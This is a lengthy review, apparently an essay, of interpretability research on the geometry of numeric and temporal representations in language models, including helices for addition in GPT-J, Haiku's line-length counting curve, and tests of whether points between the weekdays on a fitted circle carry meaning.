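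"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" traces how GPT-J adds two numbers. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, copy the helices for both numbers to the "=" token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Each layer also has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes each token separately. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn the two helices into a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into a score for each possible answer. At some layers, a nine-term helix for the sum reproduced the activation at "=" better than 27 principal components did.

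Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step in which the model multiplies cosines and sines, and the case for the Clock depends on that step. The residual stream adds activations together, which is enough to add the linear terms, 6 and 8. But adding two points on a circle gives the direction midway between them, so at period 10, 6 and 8 give 7 instead of 4. Some small networks use a different method, the Pizza algorithm, which starts from this midpoint, half the summed angle, and doubles it. Finding helices for 6 and 8 and then one for 14 therefore doesn't show which method produced the sum. The helix for the sum also explained less in Llama than in the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm.

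GPT-J's mistakes fit the idea that it represents an answer's last digit precisely and its size roughly. Exactly 10 too low accounted for 45.7 percent of its wrong numerical answers, and exactly 10 too high for 27.9 percent. Failure to carry doesn't explain the low answers, because they were no more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more.

### Digits, neurons and number lines

Errors that are multiples of ten would also be likely if the model stored each digit separately. Levy and Geva (2024) propose this in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, with a separate circle each for the units, tens and hundreds digits. The numbers 40 and 49 share a position on their tens circle but are 32.4° apart on the period-100 circle.

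Levy and Geva trained a circular probe for each digit on 1,800 numbers and tested the probes on 200 others. On average across all but the earliest layers, the probes recovered every digit for 91 percent of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92 percent in Mistral 7B. Probes trained to read the whole number from a single circle with 2,000 positions succeeded less than 1 percent of the time.

These probes can't distinguish a tens-digit circle from a period-100 circle. Turning the period-100 circle back by 16.2° puts every number from 0 to 99 within 16.2° of the position for its tens digit, which is inside the 18° limit for rounding to the right digit. A digit probe would therefore also work well if the numbers lay on the helix, as long as the activations weren't too noisy.

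The interventions give the digit account some support. Levy and Geva prompted Llama with problems such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, magnifying the change by a factor of 19. This should shift the digit by 5, so that moving the tens digit turns 375 into 325. The model gave the intended number only 10 to 15 percent of the time, depending on the digit, though about half of the outputs were close, for example with the new digit off by one. An intervention along a straight line gave the exact result less than 1 percent of the time. Levy and Geva acknowledge that the model may hold other representations of the same number.

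Their best evidence against a plain number line comes from comparisons. They asked Llama which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differed in one digit. If the model placed numbers on a line, a difference in the hundreds should be much easier to detect than one in the units. But the model was wrong for 8 percent of the pairs that differed in the hundreds, 3 percent in the tens and 6 percent in the units.

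A line would also have to be extremely accurate to support addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 99 with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit, and tried adding numbers by adding their positions on it. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20 percent of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80 percent of the time. Even this fit leaves a typical error of about 1.6, and an error of 0.5 is enough to make an answer wrong. A compressed line, on which 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200, has the same weakness. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) describes earlier probes for the logarithm of a number, whose estimates rose and fell with the true value but were rarely exact. Models may well use such lines to judge size, but they need something more precise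 to produce exact sums.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, doubt that models use a single algorithm for arithmetic. They studied individual neurons in four models, including GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, and found that many follow simple rules. One neuron in Llama is active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result has a particular remainder. For 226 − 68, several such neurons each slightly raise the score of 158, and together they give it the highest score. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

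In Llama, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough to answer correctly, and an automatic procedure matched 91 percent of them to a rule. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy fell less on other problems, which is good evidence that the neurons help solve the problems their rules cover.

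The helix and the heuristics partly describe different things. A neuron that responds to results ending in 8 could be reading the period-10 circle, and one that responds to results between 150 and 180 could be reading the line or a long period. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs to GPT-J's important neurons as waves in a, b and a + b. When they replaced the real inputs with these modelled ones, the model kept about 75 percent of its performance. Researchers still dispute whether the neurons together carry out the angle-addition identities or a looser collection of rules that often gives the same answer. The evidence that the model stores numbers on a helix is much better than the evidence that it adds them with the Clock method.

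### Whose shape is it?

When a probe finds a circle for the last digit of an answer, that circle may be a by-product of the shape of another quantity's representation. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, tested for this in the same three models as Kantamneni and Tegmark, using addition and multiplication of two-digit numbers. They examined 108 quantities, such as the digits of each number, the carry and the sum, but only at the "=" token and only in problems the model solved.

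Kumar and colleagues first compared several shapes by how well each predicted the activations, with a penalty for unused flexibility. A ribbon, which is a helix whose radius changes with the number, did best in 1,208 of 1,457 comparisons. A torus, which combines two circles with different periods, did best in 230, the plain circle in four and the ordinary helix in two. These results refine the earlier account more than they contradict it, because the researchers tested a helix with a single period, not the four-period helix. They also suggest that the ribbon may partly reflect the token they chose, since activations at "=" are already turning towards the direction that produces the answer.

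Next, they removed the directions belonging to related quantities and fitted the shape again. If its advantage over a smooth curve grew, they classified the shape as the quantity's own. Otherwise, they classified it as inherited from the related quantities. Of 1,330 classifications, 81 percent were "inherited", including all 217 for carries and digits of the answer. For some of these quantities, arithmetic makes that result almost inevitable. In 23 × 17 = 391, the final 1 comes from 3 × 7 = 21, so the average activation for answers ending in 1 is an average over products such as 21. Removing the directions for those products therefore removes most of what distinguishes the digit.

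Finally, they erased the directions that the shape occupies. Accuracy fell by 7.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.6 points when they erased everything the probe had found. For addition in Llama, the figures were only 2.0 and 6.3 points, which fits the weaker evidence for the Clock in that model. Of the 1,330 cases, 46 passed every test: the quantity was readable, its shape was clear, the shape was specific to that quantity, and erasing it affected the answer. The thresholds were strict and many cases overlap, so 46 isn't a count of genuine shapes. But the result means a circle for the answer's last digit is weak evidence that the model represents that digit separately. None of these interventions moved an activation around its shape, so they don't test whether the order of values around it matters.

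### Quantity or notation

The generalised helix as a whole has the same topology as the line of integers, because its linear term keeps growing and so it never closes. But its distances don't match the distances between integers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the distance between two numbers' activations rises and falls with a period of 10 as the difference between the numbers grows.

The period-10 circle by itself closes, and its structure matches that of remainders after division by ten. Adding any number with remainder 6 to any number with remainder 8 gives a sum with remainder 4. The circle therefore preserves how remainders add but loses all information about the numbers' size.

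A number's remainder when divided by ten doesn't depend on how the number is written, but its last digit does. Fourteen eggs packed in tens leave four over, whether fourteen is written "14" in decimal or "16" in octal, which counts in eights. In ordinary text, which uses decimal, the remainder and the last digit always agree, so the circle fits both equally well.

One way to separate them is to test remainders for other divisors, since nothing about quantity itself favours ten over seven. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 300-million-parameter transformer on ordinary web text and tested whether a linear probe could read various remainders from its number tokens. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 96 for division by 2, 85 for 10, 64 for 5, 35 for 4, and close to 0 for 3, 7 and 9. The three highest scores are for exactly the remainders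 that the last digit determines, while the remainder for 4 depends on the last two digits. Levy and Geva found a similar pattern. Their probes recovered the full number over 90 percent of the time in base 10, but less than about 20 percent of the time in most other bases.

This preference could still come from the quantities people write about. Prices and round numbers favour tens, and Fu and colleagues found periods of 2, 5 and 10 even in how often each number appears in text. To remove that influence, they trained models from scratch only on addition, written in different bases. In base 10, remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 could be read perfectly from the models. In base 15, the readable remainders were those for 3, 5 and 15. The integers and their sums are the same in any base, so the written form must have determined the periods.

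Changing only the tokens had a similar effect. In one experiment, the models added numbers of up to nine digits, which the tokenizer split into groups of three. Each group of the answer is then a sum with the thousands dropped, and since 1,000 is 2³ × 5³, learning remainders for 2 and 5 helps with the task itself. These models learned the remainders for 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. In another experiment, every number was below 1,000 and had its own token. Those models learned which numbers add up to which, but this was not enough to produce a period-10 circle. Their accuracy on the remainders stayed near chance, and the periods varied with the training method and the random starting point.

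But the circle depends on more than numerals having a last digit. Base 16 numerals have one too, yet the models' periods were arbitrary and accuracy on the remainders stayed at chance. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the factors of the base. Ten is 2 × 5 and fifteen is 3 × 5, so a model can break the sum of two digits into smaller independent problems. Sixteen doesn't allow this because it is a power of 2. If they are right, notation shapes the activations when it makes the calculation easier.

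These experiments show that notation helps to cause the circle, but not that the circle represents notation. A model that learns about remainders from last digits may still end up representing remainders. The better test is to give one trained model the same quantity in different forms. Levy and Geva did a limited version of this test in Llama 3 8B, where they applied probes trained only on numerals to the words "zero" to "fifty". At the best layer, the probes were 68.6 percent accurate. The circles therefore don't depend entirely on written digits, but English number words are mostly decimal too, so the last digit is as easy to read from "twenty-two" as from "22".

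Octal numerals could help show whether a model's period-10 circle tracks the last written digit or the remainder after division by ten, because octal uses familiar digits for different quantities. In octal, "20" means sixteen. If a model interprets octal correctly, placing "20" at 0° would mean the circle tracks the last written digit, while placing it at 216°, the position of 6, would suggest that it tracks the remainder. Only the 0° result would be easy to interpret, because a model could also produce 216° by converting octal "20" to decimal "16" and representing the last digit of that. None of these studies ran such a test on a model trained on ordinary text.

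## Curves and surfaces for continuous quantities

Some quantities that language models track, such as the number of characters so far in a line, never appear in the text, so notation can't explain the shape of the activations that represent them. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, represents this count along a curve and compares it with the line width to determine when to start a new line.

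### Counting the characters in a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines with a fixed maximum width. To predict such text, a model must predict newlines, the tokens that end each line. In the researchers' main example, the maximum width is 50 characters and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", uses 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs nine more with its space, so Haiku should predict a newline. A shorter word such as "tin" would fit. The tokens don't explicitly give the number of characters used, the maximum width or the length of the next word. The researchers also rewrapped prose to 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters. Haiku adapted to all of them, usually placing newlines correctly by the third line.

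Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150, and six principal components captured 95 percent of the variance among these averages. The averages form a curve that winds like a helix through the first three components and twists in a more complicated way through the other three. A linear probe can still predict the count from activations after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985, because a curve can rise steadily in one direction while it bends in others.

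The researchers also used a dictionary of features, similar to a sparse autoencoder, which splits the curve into ten overlapping stretches. For example, one feature is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Features for higher counts cover wider ranges. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* applied the same set-up to open models and found features that also peak at particular positions in the line. A model's size alone didn't determine how well it predicted newlines.

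Haiku builds the count from the lengths of individual tokens, which their embeddings (the activations before any layer) already encode. Attention heads affect the count four times as much as the MLPs do. For the first few tokens of a line, each of five important heads in the first layer attends only to the newline before the line. The head then spreads its attention over recent tokens, and eventually the newline is out of range. Its attention to the newline therefore gives a rough count of tokens, which the head converts to characters at about four per token. A head that starts spreading its attention after four tokens and reaches back over eight would contribute about 16 characters while it attends only to the newline, and about 48 once the newline is out of range. The head also corrects for tokens in range that are longer or shorter than average.

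The heads switch at different points, so their estimates complement one another. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added together. The five heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. After layer 1, the estimate is typically off by about five characters, but it becomes more precise in the next layers.

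### Why the curve ripples

Haiku's curve is a compromise between placing the 150 counts along a straight line and giving each count its own perpendicular direction. Neighbouring counts must differ by more than the noise, so a line would have to be very long, and the activation for 150 would be far larger than the one for 1. Transformers also rescale activations before using them, which would leave the high counts on the line pointing in almost the same direction. Perpendicular directions would avoid these problems but would take 150 dimensions.

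Gurnee and colleagues explain its shape by starting from an ideal code, in which each count is similar to its neighbours and unrelated to all other counts. Such a code needs many dimensions. Compressing it into a few introduces errors in a regular pattern, which is easiest to see if the counts form a circle and so have no ends. Suppose the code keeps only five dimensions: a constant and two Fourier features, one that goes round the circle once and one that goes round twice. If all five have equal weight, the cosine similarity between two points an angle θ apart is

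(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5

The similarity is 1 when θ is zero, falls to 0 at 72°, reaches −0.25 at about 104°, and rises to 0.2 on the opposite side of the circle. Engineers call this overshoot ringing. Haiku's counts show the same pattern, with negative similarity at moderate distances and positive similarity further away. The curve has to bend back and forth to produce this pattern, and these bends are the ripples. Fourier components describe the measured curve well, explaining at most 10 percent less variance than the same number of principal components.

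The researchers also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbors on either side in the sequence and repelled the rest, and the points settled into a rippled curve. Ripples can therefore appear without language or counting when many ordered values have to stay distinguishable in a few dimensions, so they are weak evidence about what a particular curve represents. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* derives similar ripples from how often words occur together.

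### Comparing the count with the width

The activation at each newline token represents the width of the line that the token ends as a point on a second curve. In the residual stream, the directions for a count and an equal width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Haiku uses attention heads to compare the count with the width. A head applies one matrix to the current activation and another to each earlier activation, then takes the inner product of the results. The larger the product, the more the head attends to that earlier token.

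In some heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, these matrices twist one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, with a cosine similarity of almost 1. If the offset were five characters, the head would attend most strongly to the newline when the count was 45 and the width 50, or when the count was 75 and the width 80. A random head in the same layer produced almost no alignment.

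This comparison would fail if the counts lay on a straight line. The inner product would then be proportional to the count times the width, so 40 characters in an 80-character line would give the same result as 50 in a 64-character line, even though the first line has 40 characters left and the second has 14. The comparison also depends on the order of the counts. A single linear transformation has to shift every count by the same amount, and most tightly winding curves don't allow this. Curves made of Fourier features do, because adding five to a value turns each feature by a fixed angle. If the counts were scrambled along the curve, a six-dimensional transformation would have too little freedom to match them all with the right widths.

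One boundary head isn't enough to determine how many characters remain, because its output is similar for 5 and 17. Haiku has sets of about three boundary heads with different offsets. Their outputs add up to a new curve on which the numbers of characters remaining are evenly spaced. This curve covers a smaller range than the character count, and two dimensions capture 92 percent of its variance.

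Haiku still has to compute whether the next word fits on the line. About 90 percent of the way through the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next token are represented in perpendicular subspaces. Adding the two representations therefore preserves both values, and a flat boundary can separate the combinations in which the token fits from those in which it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues located this boundary from average activations and tested it on real text. In pairs of one token that should come before a newline and one that shouldn't, the boundary ranked the two correctly 91 percent of the time. Some of the errors come from Haiku's predictions of the next word.

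### Changing the count

To test whether Haiku uses the curve, the researchers first set the activations' components in the count subspace to zero in one early layer. As a baseline, they removed a random subspace of the same size. Zeroing the count subspace made Haiku much worse at predicting newlines but hardly affected its performance on other tokens. This shows that the subspace matters for line breaks, but not that the position on the curve does.

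They then changed the count in the aluminum example. At the last two tokens, in three adjacent early layers, they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count. Changing only the six dimensions that contain the curve was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. They had similar success editing the two-dimensional subspace that represents the number of characters remaining.

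Some of the attention heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attend to the characters "@@". In git diffs, which list changes to computer code, these characters mark a place where a line count might need to restart. As a further test, Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the line's length. The heads attended to it, and the insertion disrupted the newline prediction, which originally had a probability of 0.79. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested had a moderate effect and left the newline as the top prediction. The few that disrupted it substantially were mostly code symbols, and strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to have larger effects.

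These results support the claim that networks use the geometry better than the weekday interventions of Engels and colleagues. The patching shows that the count controls the line break, and the boundary heads' weights show how the calculation uses the count's order. The heads' attention also peaks at different distances from the end of the line, as expected from their weights. But no intervention changed the twist, so the evidence for it is less direct. The researchers also don't know how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines.

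The smoothness of the curve shows that neighbouring character counts have similar activations, which would be just as useful if the points between those activations had no meaning. It isn't evidence for the continuity claim, because a character count can't be 42.5.

### Distance along a curve

Modell and colleagues' theory, which predates the work on Haiku, explains how a curve can preserve distances while bending through many dimensions. A curve with the same topology as its domain also preserves lengths if the cosine similarity of the activations for two nearby values z and z′ is

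g(d(z, z′)²)

where d is the distance in the domain and g is a smooth function that decreases from 1. The theory scales every activation to length 1, so the squared straight-line distance between two activations is 2 − 2g(d²). When d is very small, this is approximately −2g′(0)d², where g′(0) is the slope of g at zero, which is negative. Each tiny step along the curve is therefore √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the matching step in the domain. Adding up the steps shows that the same factor applies to every path, however much the curve bends.

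This requires similarity to track distance only between nearby values. It allows ringing, in which the representations of two distant values are more similar than those of two values a moderate distance apart. Modell and colleagues found that cosine similarity stopped tracking distance for dates far apart in the year.

They also suggest that the bending occurs because later layers read activations largely through linear operations. Such an operation can recover a value from a simple arc, and extra dimensions let it recover other functions of the value too, such as its square. This fits Haiku's line breaks, where the extra dimensions allow the boundary heads to compare two counts.

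To test the theory, Modell and colleagues defined the distance between two dates as the number of days by the shorter way round the year, and the distance between two colours as the angle between their hues on the colour wheel. They obtained vectors for both from an OpenAI model that converts a passage of text into 3,072 numbers, and reduced the vectors' dimension with PCA. They then estimated distances along each curve by adding up short steps between neighbouring points. For dates, these distances had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days.

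The evidence for colours was weaker. The hues formed a closed curve in the order red, purple, blue, green, yellow, orange and back to red, but the distances matched the colour wheel only roughly. Modell and colleagues had also removed some outliers and colours with low saturation or high brightness, which makes a curve based on hue easier to find. Still, the order shows that the vectors match colour as people perceive it better than they match wavelength, because red and violet are close together on the colour wheel but at opposite ends of the visible spectrum.

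In GPT-2 small, the years of the twentieth century were in almost perfect order, but recent years were too far apart to match the calendar. Modell and colleagues then used a logarithmic scale, placing each year at log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. The correlation between distances on the scale and distances in the activations rose to 0.99.

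That result is less impressive than it looks, because any curve that doesn't cross itself would fit perfectly if the distance between two years were defined as the length of the curve between them. The logarithmic scale is better than that definition because it has a simple formula and uses a date chosen for a reason. But the researchers introduced it after the ordinary calendar had failed, so it needs testing on other models with other release dates. They also didn't intervene on the model, so their tests support the arrangement claim but not the use claim.

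### Places, dates and other domains

Earlier researchers mostly tested whether a linear probe could read a quantity from a language model's activations, without examining the shape it formed there. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used such probes to read the coordinates of places and the release dates of songs, films and books. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026), Modell used their data to look for the underlying shapes in Llama 2-7B. Modell's method searches for the functions of the date that a linear probe can read best, rather than training a probe only on the date itself, and uses them to reconstruct the curve that the dates form.

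For 29,503 works released between 1950 and 2020, the function most readable from the activations was very close to the release date. Other readable functions together roughly separated the decades. For 17,381 places in the United States, the most readable function was easier to read than either latitude or longitude, and after a rotation many functions picked out individual states. The surface therefore contains more than the distances on a flat map. It may put two nearby towns further apart if a state border runs between them.

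Modell also steered the release dates Llama gave for 1,400 works. The intervention added 100 times the fitted curve's point for a target year to the activation at the last token of each title. Llama became more likely to give a year within two years of the target, though the effect depended strongly on the target and vanished by layer 20. Because the curve summarises thousands of works, this suggests that Llama uses it to produce dates in a similar way across titles. But multiplying by 100 pushes the activation far beyond the curve, so the result is weaker evidence about how Llama processes ordinary activations.

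Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied a wider range of domains in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. Using templates that varied one quantity at a time, they found curved arrangements for ages, temperatures, days, years, colours and political bias. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as another dimension, which is closer to the full domain of colour than a single circle of hues. When the researchers moved activations between the averages for different values, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly, for example when it described temperatures in words. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* reports a similar experiment with weekdays, where it is harder to establish what the points in between mean. Bhalla and colleagues caution that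 the term "manifold" is used partly by convention and partly in hope, since nobody has shown that these shapes meet the strict mathematical definition.

Their results also suggest that an earlier search could have missed many such shapes. Engels and colleagues had grouped a sparse autoencoder's directions by cosine similarity and found few circles. When Bhalla and colleagues tried this on the main features for colours, days and temperatures, it failed to sort them into the right groups. Grouping features by when they were active worked better, because features for different parts of the same curve can point in quite different directions. This comparison used only three features per domain. A search based on which features were active together also found an unexpected shape, for the degree of measurement error in scientific text.

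Besides time, the curve for years may also partly reflect how years are written as numerals. In most of the autoencoders that Bhalla and colleagues trained, some features were active for one year in every ten, following the last digit, while others carried information about the decade.

### Choosing between shapes

Another curve may fit better than the one found, so Tiblias and colleagues compared shapes by their stress on held-out data. They tested seven candidates on each domain, including logarithmic versions of the line and the half-circle. Their prompts described three people doing something at different times and ended with an unfinished sentence about one of them, such as "The first person that took a bus was". They measured activations at the date, at the end of the prompt and at the answer, in models with 2 to 70 billion parameters.

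The best-fitting shape depended on the question. At the end of the prompt, a circle usually fit the dates best when the question was who came first, while clusters fit the same dates best when the question was who was born in spring. In one example from Llama-3.2-3B, the dates still formed a circle where the prompt mentioned them, so the model rearranged the information between that token and the end of the prompt. Describing a model's shape for dates is therefore misleading without specifying the task and the position in the text.

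Tiblias and colleagues argue that the best-fitting shape, a circle, reflects the repeating year. But deciding who took a bus first requires placing January before December, and a circle puts them next to each other. A line or a half-circle would be more useful for this task. The model could encode the order elsewhere in the activation, or the circle could be left over from how the model represents dates in general.

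Durations and frequencies fit logarithmic lines, on which the step from days to weeks is about as long as the step from months to years. The researchers acknowledge that they chose durations with roughly logarithmic spacing, so this result may come from their data. For world cities, a sphere fit better than a flat map in all three models tested, though not by much. In Llama-3.2-3B, the sphere scored 2.29 and the next-best shape 2.12, where higher is better. This suggests that the model learned something about distances on a globe from text.

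To test whether the models use these arrangements, Tiblias and colleagues added random noise to the activations in the first layer. Noise in the subspace fitted to the dates reduced accuracy, even when the subspace had only two dimensions. The same noise had no detectable effect in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions. The models therefore rely on information in the fitted subspace, but the test doesn't show whether the order of the dates matters. Among models that did better than guessing, those with better-fitting shapes also tended to answer more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.51. A well-trained model could have both clearer shapes and better answers without one causing the other.

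## Whether the points between the weekdays mean anything

Points between the tested values on a curve for ages or temperatures could easily have meaning, because there are ages and temperatures in between. The week is a harder case because no day falls between Tuesday and Wednesday. The continuity claim is that the points between days on the circle still stand for something intermediate.

To test this, Gupta and colleagues looked for real inputs whose activations fall between those for the weekdays, and for intermediate effects of such points on the model's behaviour. For instance, a point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday might make the model behave as though the time were midnight, or as though the text could mean either day.

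*MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that locate concepts in activations, uses a looser test. It inserts points from a fitted shape into the model and checks that the outputs all concern the concept and cover all its values. The weekday circle could pass this test even if no point on it represented anything between two days. For example, every point between Tuesday and Wednesday might make the model write about one of those two days, and the outputs would still all concern weekdays.

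### Early and late on the same day

In Engels and colleagues' plots from ordinary text, the days sat at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them. To test whether activations could fall between the days, they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and projected the layer 30 activations onto the circle's plane. The early version of each day lay towards the day before, and the late version towards the day after. "Morning" and "evening" had a similar effect. The researchers concluded that the circle represents time as continuous.

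The shifts are in the right direction, but the evidence is only a plot. Engels and colleagues didn't try phrases unrelated to time, which might have moved the days just as far. They also didn't test whether the model uses the shift as a time of day. Layer 30 is near the end of Mistral's 32 layers, so little computation remains after it.

### Steering around a fitted curve

The best evidence for continuity comes from steering. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues averaged Llama-3.1-8B's layer 28 activations for each weekday, taken just before the model answers a weekday arithmetic question, and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They then fitted a second curve to the model's answers.

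For each question, they recorded eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other words. These are the coordinates of a point in what they call behaviour space. They measured distances there with the Hellinger distance:

d(p, q) = (1/√2) · √[Σ(√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²]

The distance is 0 if two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they have no possible answer in common. The circle appears because the model gives some probability to neighbouring days. If the model were always certain, every pair of days would be at distance 1 and there would be no circle. If it instead gave the right day 90 percent and each neighbour 5 percent, the distance would be 0.76 for adjacent days, 0.97 for days two apart and 1 for days three apart.

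Distances along the activation curve correlated at 0.99 with distances along the behaviour curve, compared with 0.89 for straight-line distances between activations. However, distances along any two closed curves will correlate highly if the curves pass through the days in the same order at fairly even intervals. The result therefore confirms that both curves follow the order of the weekdays, but it does not show that the points between days mean anything.

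Next, Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation from each day to every other day in 50 steps. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability shifted smoothly from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday and Thursday. Along a straight line, it jumped between days that aren't adjacent, and some of it went to words that aren't weekdays. In total, the outputs deviated from the behaviour curve by 0.34 with steering along the activation curve and by 0.93 with steering in a straight line. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the straight-line method replaced the whole activation, while the curve method replaced only its 64 leading principal components.

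The researchers also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path along the behaviour curve and used an optimiser, starting from a straight line, to find activations that would produce the outputs on that path. The resulting activations followed the activation curve more closely than the straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 compared with 0.42.

Some of the orderliness in this match is built in, though Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a shorter account of the same work, presents the match as striking because steering could have produced messy, unrelated changes in the output. The curve passes exactly through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, so moving along it from Monday to Thursday inserts both averages on the way. Only the stretches between averages test continuity. At layer 28, activations translate fairly directly into scores for words, so blending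 the activations for two similar answers would tend to shift probability gradually from one to the other, whether or not the points between them mean anything.

Goodfire also says that the model's unsteered activations and outputs form seven clusters. This suggests that the activations produced by the questions leave most of the space between days empty.

### A staircase with seven steps

Gupta and colleagues intervened much earlier in the network, at layer 2. They mainly used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", because arithmetic questions push the model to name a day, which might make the representation look discrete. Weekday names had 74 percent of the next-token probability in the arithmetic questions, but only 2 percent at the end of these sentences. The researchers moved the activation for the day's name around a fitted curve at constant speed, then measured the effect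 at the end of the sentence.

The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days, like a staircase with seven steps, whereas equal movements might be expected to have similar effects if position on the circle were a continuous variable. Gupta and colleagues saw the same pattern when they used the arithmetic questions and steered the day named in the question. When they steered at the answer position at layer 28, the output changed smoothly, as Wurgaft and colleagues had found.

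They attribute the difference to the number of layers after each intervention. After an early intervention, later layers can amplify some differences and suppress others, and the steps became sharper with depth. The two interventions on the arithmetic questions also targeted different tokens, which was unavoidable because at layer 2 the model has not yet computed an answer to steer.

A second test measured sensitivity at points inside, on and outside the circle. Previous research had found that activations from real inputs often lie on plateaus, where small changes have little effect on later layers, separated by boundaries where small changes have much larger effects. Gupta and colleagues computed the Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the layer 28 activation changes when each number in the layer 2 activation changes slightly. They summarised it by its Frobenius norm, the square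 root of the sum of its squared entries.

In Llama, the norm had seven minima, one centred on each day. These regions of low sensitivity extended towards the centre and beyond the circle, like the spokes of a wheel. For points on the circle, the table shows how many times more sensitive the models were between days than at them.

| Model | Overall (norm) | Moving along the circle | Moving towards or away from the centre | Moving in a random direction off the circle |
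|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.12 | 3.71 | 1.14 | 1.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.30 | 6.68 | 1.39 | 1.25 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.01 | 1.34 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

In Llama and Mistral, the difference is large for movement along the circle but modest in other directions. In GPT-2 XL, it is small along the circle and absent in other directions.

The steps might arise simply because the vocabulary has separate words for the seven days. To check this, Gupta and colleagues excluded the weekday names from Llama's output by setting their logits to minus infinity. The overall change in the output became much smaller, but the seven peaks remained. The tokens whose scores followed the sevenfold pattern most closely weren't weekday names, and their output directions were no more similar to those of weekday names than random tokens' were.

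These controls make it unlikely that the day names alone cause the staircase, but the model could still be tracking time continuously. Such a model should answer in steps when the question asks only for a day, because two days after Tuesday morning and two days after late Tuesday night are both Thursday. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the causes of plateaus are poorly understood and that low sensitivity may not reliably identify natural activations. The high sensitivity between days could also depend on which curve they used to fill the gaps.

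### Time of day and uncertainty

A more direct test is to ask the model for something that should change between one day and the next. Gupta and colleagues first used sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 clock times. They reproduced the effect that Engels and colleagues had found, in which early times shift the activation towards the previous day and late times shift it towards the next. But the largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while adjacent days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the hours were spread evenly around the circle, with noon at each day's centre, 11 pm would be almost 24 degrees from the centre. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy" and "notably dusty", shifted the activation about as much as the clock times did.

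The model does represent the hour, but almost entirely outside the circle's plane, which contained only 0.2 percent of the variation among the averages for different hours. To test which part of the representation affects the output, the researchers used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". They calculated the model's average predicted hour from 625 ways of writing a time, such as "7pm" and "19:00", and repeated the test on 84 prompts and at layers 2 to 28.

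If the curve represented continuous time, moving the activation halfway to an adjacent day should suggest a departure near midnight. This movement changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute, and an equally large movement in a random direction had a similarly negligible effect. But when the researchers moved the activation the same distance along the difference between "late" and "early", excluding any movement along the circle, the prediction became 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on the direction. The intervention was therefore strong enough to change the predicted hour, but position along the circle didn't control it. This is much better evidence against a continuous circle of time than the staircase is.

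The points between the weekdays could still represent uncertainty about the day, which would fit the smooth transfer of probability that Wurgaft and colleagues observed. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." For all 21 pairs of days, they varied the balance in five stages, from "always" on the first day and "never" on the second to the reverse. They read the activations at the final full stop.

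As the balance became more even, the activations moved towards the centre of the circle along one of the two days' spokes. At an even split, they were 21 to 27 percent closer to the centre than when the sentence pointed to only one day. For days two apart, the angle from the nearest spoke stayed about the same, at 0.19 to 0.22 of the angle between adjacent days. When the balance shifted towards the other day, most activations lay along that day's spoke instead. Averaging all the activations could hide this, because the average of a Monday cluster and a Wednesday cluster lies between them even if no activation does.

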